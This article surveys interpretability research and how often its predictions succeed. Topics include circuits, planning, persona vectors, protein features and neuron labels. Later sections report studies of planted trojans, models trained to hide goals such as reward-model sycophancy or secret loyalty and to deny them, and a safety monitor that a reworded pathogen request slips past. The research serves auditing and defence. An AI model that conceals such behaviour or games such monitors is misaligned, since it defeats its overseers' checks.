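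If a supposed concept were just an arbitrary collection of positions, studying some of them shouldn't help players with the rest. But the study tested only four players, and strong players may improve at any kind of puzzle with practice. A fair baseline would be the improvement of equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. Even a clear advantage over that baseline would show only that people can learn the concept. To show that AlphaZero uses it, researchers would have to suppress the concept inside the network and check whether its play gets worse in positions that involve the concept but not in others.

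## How do predictions made about language and protein models compare?

Researchers can check predictions about language models almost as easily as predictions about chess networks when the task has a single right answer, such as a name or a line break. Predictions about a model's character are much harder to check. With protein models, researchers can use the same feature to predict either what the model will do or what a protein contains, and the two predictions need different tests.

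### A name mentioned twice

GPT-2 small is an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to 26 of the heads. Their account has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has occurred before.
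2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

If this is right, mentioning Mary twice should make the model err more often, because the heads would detect the repetition of her name too. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. For comparison, they added sentences that mentioned John again.

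| Added sentence | Model prefers the wrong name | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 3.55 |
| Mentions John again | 0.4% | 3.64 |
| Mentions Mary again | 23.4% | 1.23 |

The comparison shows that an extra sentence isn't enough to confuse the model. The result also contradicts the natural guess that mentioning a name more often makes the model more likely to say it. But in all the original sentences, the right name appeared once and the wrong name twice, so someone who had only read them could have guessed that the model picks the name that appears once and predicted the same failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

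The three steps also predict a larger failure than the one that occurred. When both names are repeated, the model should have no basis for choosing and be wrong about half the time, but it still preferred the right name in 76.6 percent of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examined this discrepancy using 200 sentences of each kind, in both the full model and the isolated circuit, where averages replace everything outside the 26 heads and their connections. The last two columns give average logit differences, and positive values favor the right name.

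| Mentions of the right name | What the three steps imply | Isolated circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | right name | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Two | no clear answer | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Three | wrong name | 3.17 | 1.23 |

A difference of 2.12 gives the right name about 89 percent of the two names' combined probability. The full model did better than the three steps imply, but worse than the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit did so well because the averages used to isolate it block the route by which a repeated "Mary" would reach the heads that detect repetition. Only the second "John" gets through, so the circuit always suppresses John.

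The list of heads held up better than the description of what they do. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some extra connections. The account also leaves out some influences on the answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the circuit with the full model on a million pairs of inputs and found that the worst mismatches depended on the place and the object in the sentence. They were especially large for romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace", though the object shouldn't matter if the model only detects repeated names.

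### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers traced which sparse features had contributed to "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

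The researchers' first prediction was wrong, and they formed the planning interpretation to fit what they saw. That interpretation led to new tests, and they fixed the features' labels before running them. If the features are a plan, changing them at the line break should change both the last word and the words that lead up to it, and it did. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose words that led to "habit" instead. In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

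They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the model built a sentence around the added word, much as the edited Sokoban network completed a route that researchers had partly written.

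Chance can't explain this, since few lines about moonlight end in "green". It's less clear how strictly the researchers scored the results, because one published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The 70 percent also doesn't measure how often the model plans without interference. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

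Later studies of other models seem to disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested simpler steering on 23 open-weight models with 1,050 lines of verse, and reports that it changed both the planned rhyme and the words leading to it in all of them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families with probes and activation patching. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

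These results may be compatible. A model could normally take the rhyme directly from the end of the first line, but still respond if someone adds a strong signal at the line break. Steering would then succeed even though the model doesn't usually store a plan there.

### Counting to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines the same Claude model on a task with a more exact answer. In fixed-width text, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. According to the paper, the model does this without seeing the page by counting the characters in the current line, comparing the count with the width of earlier lines, and checking whether the space left fits the word it plans to write.

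In the researchers' main example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. Adding "aluminum" and a space would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. "Tin" would fit, bringing it to only 46. If they lowered the model's internal count to 41 or less, "aluminum" should seem to fit too.

They found that the count lies along a curve in six of the model's many dimensions. To change it, they took the activations *a* and calculated

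*a* − (average at the present count) + (average at the new count).

Doing this in only those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. We shouldn't expect the model to switch at exactly 41, because counts from probes of its early layers were typically off by about five characters.

The researchers also used their account to design attacks called "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count by hijacking particular attention heads. These are similar to the attacks on image classifiers, but the model's errors are easier to spot because anyone can count the characters. It's also harder to see how someone who had only observed the model's behavior would think of changing six dimensions to make a long word seem to fit.

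### Forecasting a change of character

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, and it can have unexpected side effects. Training on bad medical advice, for example, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to forecast such changes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as dishonesty. Before fine-tuning, developers would run the proposed training data through the original model and measure

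projection = average of (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is a list of activations and *v* is the persona vector. A high projection onto the dishonesty vector would suggest that the data will make the model less honest.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. But that movement can be measured only after fine-tuning, so the forecast has to come from the training data.

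To test such forecasts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. For mathematics, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme. The projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness in every subject. Ranking the datasets by these projections would therefore have worked quite well, but so would reading the answers and ranking them by how wrong they were.

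The next experiment tested whether training data asserting the same falsehood could affect a model differently. For each of 12 facts, the researchers produced two sets of training data that asserted the same false version. They made the first by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They left these instructions out of both sets. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first set caused more misalignment.

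The persona vectors did not predict this difference. Both kinds of false data had higher projections than matching true data on the vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their projections were about equal. The vectors seem to have detected that the data were false, not how much the data would change the model. In the first experiment, falsehood and misalignment increased together, as stripes and dry grass did in the toy example. Still, the vectors detected something in the false data that a safety classifier mostly missed, since it flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false dataset.

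Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that misalignment depends on how strongly the model disbelieves what it learns to say. In each of the four subjects, the original model's disbelief in the training answers correlated with later misalignment at above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. They measured disbelief from the model's multiple-choice probabilities, so this forecast doesn't require examining the model's internals. But each correlation seems to be based on only five or six datasets, and anything else that increases steadily as the answers get more wrong would also correlate well.

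Behavior in one subject can also predict behavior in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on data such as unsafe medical advice, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice about other things, such as home repairs. The two rates, *p*, followed a rule of the form

Φ⁻¹(*p* in the other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p* in the training subject),

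where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time has a position of 1, so its predicted position for home repairs is 0.1, or 54 percent. When the researchers fitted the rule to four models and predicted the fifth, it explained a median of 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent of the variation in flattery.

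This rule requires knowing how the fine-tuned model behaves in the training subject, whereas persona vectors are supposed to give a warning before any fine-tuning. But a developer could fine-tune a small model first and use the rule to predict how a larger one will behave. Persona vectors are more complex, so they should predict behavior more accurately than this method, or than a forecast based on the model's disbelief.

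### A missing label in a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids. The protein language model ESM-2 learned to fill in hidden amino acids in such chains. Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2 in *InterPLM*. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched concepts in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein descriptions, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these concepts.

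One feature activates on a particular amino acid within a short pattern called a Nudix box. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, all but one had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou suspected that the last one should have had the label too, and another database, InterPro, does list a Nudix motif for it.

This prediction was about biology, so it depended both on the feature representing Nudix boxes and on the model being right about this protein. If InterPro had not listed the motif, the model might have been wrong, the feature might have represented something slightly different, or both databases might have been incomplete. The success is also less impressive because InterPro already listed the motif, independently of ESM-2. Another feature suggested where some bacterial proteins bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say that this still needs validation.

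Simon and Zou also tested a prediction about the model. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features activate on this pattern. They took a short sequence containing one glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later. When they strengthened the three features at the visible glycine only, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the positions where the researchers strengthened them.

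This comparison makes the glycine result a fairly good test of the label "repeating glycine", because both groups of features respond to glycine but only one should affect the later position. However, the test covers only a very simple pattern and doesn't show whether a protein designed this way would fold or function.

To compare the Nudix result with a fair baseline, researchers could collect every protein that strongly activates a labeled feature but lacks that label in Swiss-Prot. They could then check how many of the suggested labels are correct and whether an ordinary search for similar sequences finds the same labels.

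### Checking, control and human guesses

Predictions about language models and protein models differ in how precisely researchers can check the results, how easily they can control the input, and how much the predictions depend on human guesses about meaning.

| Prediction | Exact answer? | Control over the input | Role of human guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words fool CLIP | yes, the object in the photograph | good, but writing covers part of the picture | naming neurons |
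| Edits redirect game-playing agents | yes, the agent's moves | very good | deciding whether a signal is a goal |
| A repeated name confuses GPT-2 | nearly | very good | small |
| Claude miscounts characters | yes | very good | small |
| Claude plans a rhyme | for the last word only | good | naming features, accepting near matches |
| Data change a model's character | no | poor | naming traits, judging answers |
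| Features affect predicted amino acids | yes | very good | naming features |
| Features reveal missing protein labels | only if other evidence exists | limited to known proteins | naming features, defining labels |

Even the name task is slightly less exact than chess, where the rules determine legal moves and checkmate. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 percent of ordinary sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports its accuracy as about 80 percent. The lower figure probably counts only cases where the model ranks the right name above every other word, and some of those words may also be reasonable continuations. There is no answer key for a model's character. Both studies of fine-tuning used language models to judge the responses, so an error shared by the judges could affect the results.

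It is easier to change one thing at a time in text than in a photograph. Researchers can replace "Mary" with "John" and leave every other word alone, whereas pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale also hides part of the whale. This advantage disappears when the input is a whole training set. The two versions of each false fact were worded differently throughout, and a simple program that only counted words could tell them apart. Some of the difference in misalignment might therefore come from the wording rather than from how strongly the model believed the claim.

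Human guesses matter even when a task has an exact answer. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress studying line breaks with probes and patching alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They succeeded after they used sparse features to find out what to look for. With proteins, few people can guess what a feature means by looking at the sequences that activate it, so researchers often ask a language model. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions, along with database information, to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation was 0.72, but without predictions from the database information alone to compare against, we can't tell how much the descriptions helped. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026)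 reports that GPT-5 labeled all 16,384 features for a newer protein model. Each label implies which other proteins should activate the feature, so researchers could test them all in the same way.

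## How often do such predictions fail, and why?

When researchers count every attempt, interpretations usually predict better than chance, but errors are common and a simple baseline often does nearly as well. Published successes can't show how often predictions fail, because researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. The activation atlas team, for example, didn't count the comparisons that suggested no attack. A fair count requires choosing the predictions before anyone knows which will come true.

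### Do written labels predict a neuron's activity?

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to some text. They scored each explanation by how well the guesses correlated with the neuron's actual activity.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into new sentences, which should all activate the neuron if the explanation was correct. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether they fitted the explanation.

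The neurons activated on 64 percent of the sentences that should have activated them. The explanations covered only 50 percent of the passages that did. The usual way to combine these two figures is the F1 score,

2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56.

GPT-4's explanations clearly captured something about these neurons, because explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. But the explanations tested were GPT-4's top 0.6 percent by its own scoring, and even some of their predictions failed. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to a sentence about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

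GPT-4's scores for the 300 explanations did not predict their F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues point out that each GPT-4 score came from only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage out of 10,000, the five random passages have about a 0.05 percent chance of including it. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

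The researchers also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's answers. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons carry the year, copying in their values from a run on the year 2000 should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, with numbers as the exception, neurons that GPT-4 had labeled with the relevant concept had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the concept had much larger effects, so useful neurons existed but the explanations mostly didn't identify them.

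This second result doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are wrong, because an explanation can correctly describe what activates a neuron even if later layers don't depend on that neuron. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and they suspect that single neurons are the wrong thing to label. Using several neurons with similar labels improved predictions. A probe trained on 16 of them reached an F1 of 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement seems to come from the probe.

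The written labels that Gu and colleagues tested on sparse image features were also far from reliable, although sparse features were supposed to be easier to label than neurons. The language model always predicted better, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, when it was given the photographs a label was based on instead of the label itself. So some of the errors come from describing the photographs in words.

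### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

Feature visualizations are supposed to show what causes a neuron to activate, while ordinary photographs might also show things that occur alongside the cause, as dog faces usually do with dog eyes. If visualizations separate the cause from what accompanies it, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a picture changes the neuron's activation.

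Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on InceptionV1, the network behind the activation atlases. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average color of what it hid. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activity most, and the other where it reduced it least. People had to say which copy would activate the unit more. Fifty people took part in each of five conditions.

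| What people saw beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

(The paper's summary gives 68 percent for feature visualizations.) The right baseline is higher than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because people shown neither visualizations nor example photographs could still do fairly well by assuming that the unit responded to the main object in the picture. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. Feature visualizations therefore added about four points to what these simple rules achieve without any information about the unit, and were no better than example photographs. The two lead authors also took the test and beat the other participants by only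 1 to 6 points.

The squares always had the same size and shape, so they often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. People also did better when the two squares differed more in their effect. A more flexible way to edit the pictures might have shown a larger benefit from the visualizations.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a later study, used an easier task. People saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units in nine models. With example photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and feature visualizations were less helpful. But the new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most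 and least in all of ImageNet, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

Even the 80 percent accuracy is partly an artifact of the task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another, presumably because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one of the answers. The first network had seemed slightly more interpretable than the second in the 2023 study (83 against 80 percent), but the second did better relative to these baselines.

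Colin and colleagues designed a task in which people can't eliminate wrong answers. Participants studied a sparse feature and then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means a click on a place with average activity for that photograph, and 100 means a click on the most active place. The typical score was 86 for features from an ordinary classifier, about 80 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model that learns from unlabeled images. So people can predict the location of many features quite well. But they were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which had the lowest location score and the least agreement between descriptions. This suggests that a feature that seems easy to understand may not be.

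The location of a feature's activity can also mislead, because attention in a vision transformer mixes information from the whole picture. The patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that seems to respond to an open mouth but also requires eyes and a nose. The label "open mouth" would correctly predict where the feature is active in pictures of roaring animals, but would wrongly predict that it is active in a picture of a mouth alone.

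### Finding flaws that somebody planted

Nobody knows in advance what a model's natural flaws are, so researchers can instead train a flaw into a model and ask other people to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 such flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier. One made it label any photograph containing a fork as "cicada", and another made it label anything with a smiley emoji as "bullfrog".

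They then used nine tools that generate or select images to reveal what makes the classifier give a particular label. For each tool, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Even with the best tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. No tool helped people find the four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

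Most of the best tools, including the automated copy/paste method, search for successful attacks. Visualizing neurons inside the network helped less than visualizing the output for the label, partly because many of the neurons had little to do with the trojan. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues gave 16 other tools a picture that contained the trigger and checked whether the tools highlighted it. Most did little better, if at all, than a program that simply marks edges.

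Casper and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures, since 12 trojans and one multiple-choice survey are a narrow test. The test was also easier than looking for a natural flaw, because training had tied most of the triggers very strongly to their labels (the patches worked at least 92 percent of the time) and the right answer was among the survey's choices.

Results have not improved much in later contests. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* describes a contest for new tools to diagnose the same trojans. The entries set a new record, but the report concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably is still difficult. In the contest described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), entrants knew what a language model had been trained to output and had to recover the text that triggered it. The best methods recovered about 16 percent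 of the triggers, and randomly sampling sentences similar to the known examples did about as well.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test that was closer to a real investigation. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. It did whatever it had learned would score well with reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without giving them any options to choose from. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

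Those three successes were real predictions, because the teams had to commit to an answer before learning the truth. But they don't show how much looking inside the model contributed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, and they all studied the same model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version. It could always chat with the version and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of version and tool.

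| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions of it and had been trained less thoroughly to deny it. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

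Some of these failures may be the investigator's fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could produce relevant evidence, the investigator might not use it, recognize it among irrelevant results or draw the right conclusion from it. A skilled person might do better with the same features. The study also lacks a useful baseline that would be easy to measure, which is how often an investigator would succeed without speaking to the model. With ten guesses, it could sometimes succeed by listing common problems such as flattery.

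### When the patch works but the label is wrong

Testing a label at least shows when it is wrong. Interventions can be more misleading, because they sometimes produce the predicted change for a reason unrelated to the interpretation.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) described one way in which this happens. Suppose that two neurons in a classifier have activations *a* and *b*. The first is 4 for a zebra photograph and 0 for a horse photograph, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every normal photograph, but later layers would respond to it if it ever changed. The information that the classifier really uses takes another route, *r*, which is also 4 for the zebra and 0 for the horse. The score for "zebra" is

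*r* + 2*b*.

A researcher who doesn't know any of this patches the horse run along the direction (1, 1), replacing only the component of (*a*, *b*) along that direction with the one from the zebra run. The zebra run's activations are (4, 0), and their component along (1, 1) is (2, 2).

| Copied from the zebra run | Horse's new (*a*, *b*) | Score for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
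| *a* only | (4, 0) | 0 |
| *b* only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |

The classifier never uses the direction (1, 1) on normal photographs, but the researcher may conclude that it represents stripes along that direction, because the last patch gives the horse exactly the zebra's score. The part of the patch along *a* supplied the difference between the two animals, and the part along *b* passed it on through a normally dormant pathway. A search for the direction with the largest effect will find this one, because patching at an angle θ from the *a* axis gives a score of 4 sin 2θ, which is highest at 45 degrees.

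Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction in GPT-2 small can be misleading on the name task, because the patch can work through a dormant pathway. They also found a direction for the same task that worked without one, so patching a direction isn't always misleading.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that it also covers some reasonable explanations, and argued that the examples in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If a network spreads one variable over several neurons, we shouldn't expect each part to work separately. This defense fails in the two-neuron example because *b* never varies on normal photographs. Real networks are harder to judge because a neuron that hardly varies on the researcher's inputs may vary a lot on others.

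### Storing a fact and changing it

An interpretation can also be right about where information is but wrong about where to intervene. To find where a language model stores a fact, such as the city that contains the Eiffel Tower, researchers can add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the normal activations one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, the fact seems to pass through that layer. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used this method, called causal tracing, to argue that middle layers store facts, and they changed facts by editing weights there.

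The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the interpretation. If they worked because the interpretation was right, edits should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact being edited. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this and found essentially no such relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of where tracing had located the fact. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, tracing helped predict success, but far less than knowing which layer they had edited.

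For example, if "Paris" has a logit of 5, of which 4 comes from layer 15, an edit to layer 6 that adds 8 to the logit for "Rome" will change the answer even if layer 6 had nothing to do with the original fact. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the new signal, but it does not show that the old fact was there. Makelov and colleagues connect this to their own result, because such an edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

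Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the fact normally passes through the model. Hase and colleagues refuted only the further prediction that that location would be the best place to edit it. The opposite error occurred in the forgotten chess puzzles, where look-ahead worked as described but other parts of the network determined the move.

### When steering works only on average

Steering results are often averages over many inputs, which can hide failures. If steering raises a behavior's logit by 3 on six inputs out of ten and lowers it by 2 on the other four, the average effect is +1. A paper could truthfully report that steering increased the behavior, even though a prediction of an increase on a particular input would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

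Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering vector on a language model varied greatly between inputs. For some behaviors, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on a large share of inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant properties of the prompts. In multiple-choice questions, for example, a vector might partly push the model toward answering "A" instead of toward the behavior in its label. Vectors often worked on new prompts, but for several behaviors they stopped working after reasonable changes in wording.

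### When the replacement network differs from the model

Most recent interpretations of language models describe a second network trained to imitate part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls it an interpretable replacement network. It can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which imitates the computation that turns one set of activations into another. If it imitates the model poorly on some input, its features may describe something the model isn't doing.

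The main example is a sentence about cultivating a pathogen. With the original wording, the most active features had labels related to microbes. After a small change in wording, the most active features were ones with labels related to workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on the labels would have let the request through.

To measure how often features change like this, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after they reworded a sentence. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table converts their averages over all layers into the approximate number of shared features.

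| Model (sparse autoencoder) | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Some of these changes may be correct. A dictionary synonym doesn't always keep a sentence's meaning, and the model itself may treat the new wording differently. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and report that replacing one word changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21 percent of the time. Looking only at the other 79 percent would help. If the features changed just as much there, the replacement network would be a more likely cause.

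Their formal method avoids part of this problem by comparing the replacement network directly with what it imitates. They take the activations produced by many rewordings and draw a region around them. A program then tries to prove that no entry in the sparse autoencoder's copy differs from the original by more than some number δ anywhere in the region. A proof gives an upper bound on the largest error, whereas a successful attack gives a lower bound.

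In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacement networks become less accurate there. Training a sparse autoencoder with this test in mind lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90 percent, but the proof guaranteed stability for only two or three of its top 20 features. If a model is sensitive to wording, an accurate copy of it will have features that are sensitive to wording too. The region also includes combinations of activations that no sentence produces, so the guarantee may be too pessimistic about real text.

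Ladner and Althoff cite two other studies that raise a more basic problem. In one, labels for sparse autoencoder features scored about the same whether the autoencoders were trained on real models or on networks with random weights. A label can therefore predict what activates a feature even when the network has learned nothing. In the other, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. Both sets could still make correct predictions, but it is hard to claim that either is the definitive list of what the model represents.

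### Which controls would catch these errors?

Each common control catches some of these errors and misses others. Comparing an intervention with random directions of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't detect a dormant pathway. If the two neurons *a* and *b* were part of a layer with 1,000 neurons, patching along a random direction would usually change the score by less than 0.02, while the misleading direction would still change it by 4. To detect the pathway, the researcher would need to patch *a* and *b* separately, as in the table, and check whether *b* ever varies on normal inputs. Random directions should also go through the same selection as the real one, as they did in the steering experiment on chess puzzles. Otherwise the researcher is comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt.

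Testing labels on new inputs reveals which ones fit only the examples they were based on, but the results depend on how researchers choose the inputs. GPT-4's explanations did well on the passages that activated a neuron most, but failed on sentences that should have activated it according to the label. A good test needs both inputs that fit the label and inputs that nearly fit it. Examples that barely activate a feature can also improve the predictions themselves, as they did for Gu and colleagues.

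Testing rival hypotheses is harder to automate because someone has to think of them, but it changed the conclusions of these studies the most. The simple hypothesis that "units respond to the main object" scores 63 percent, close to Zimmermann and colleagues' 67 percent, and the scores for sparse features are less impressive when compared with those from random networks. For steering, a simple rival is that the vector makes the model favor the letter "A", which researchers can test by shuffling the order of the answers.

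Fixing predictions in advance avoids the overfitting problem from the philosophy of science, in which researchers adjust a label to fit the result. Tests with planted flaws also prevent this, because the organizers know the answer and the investigators don't. But a method's success on planted flaws could differ greatly from its success on flaws that arise naturally. In AuditBench, giving the investigator many texts for the model to continue led to success rates above 80 percent on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, but helped much less on models that had learned the same behaviors from example conversations. A success rate on one kind of planted flaw may therefore be a poor guide even to success on another kind.
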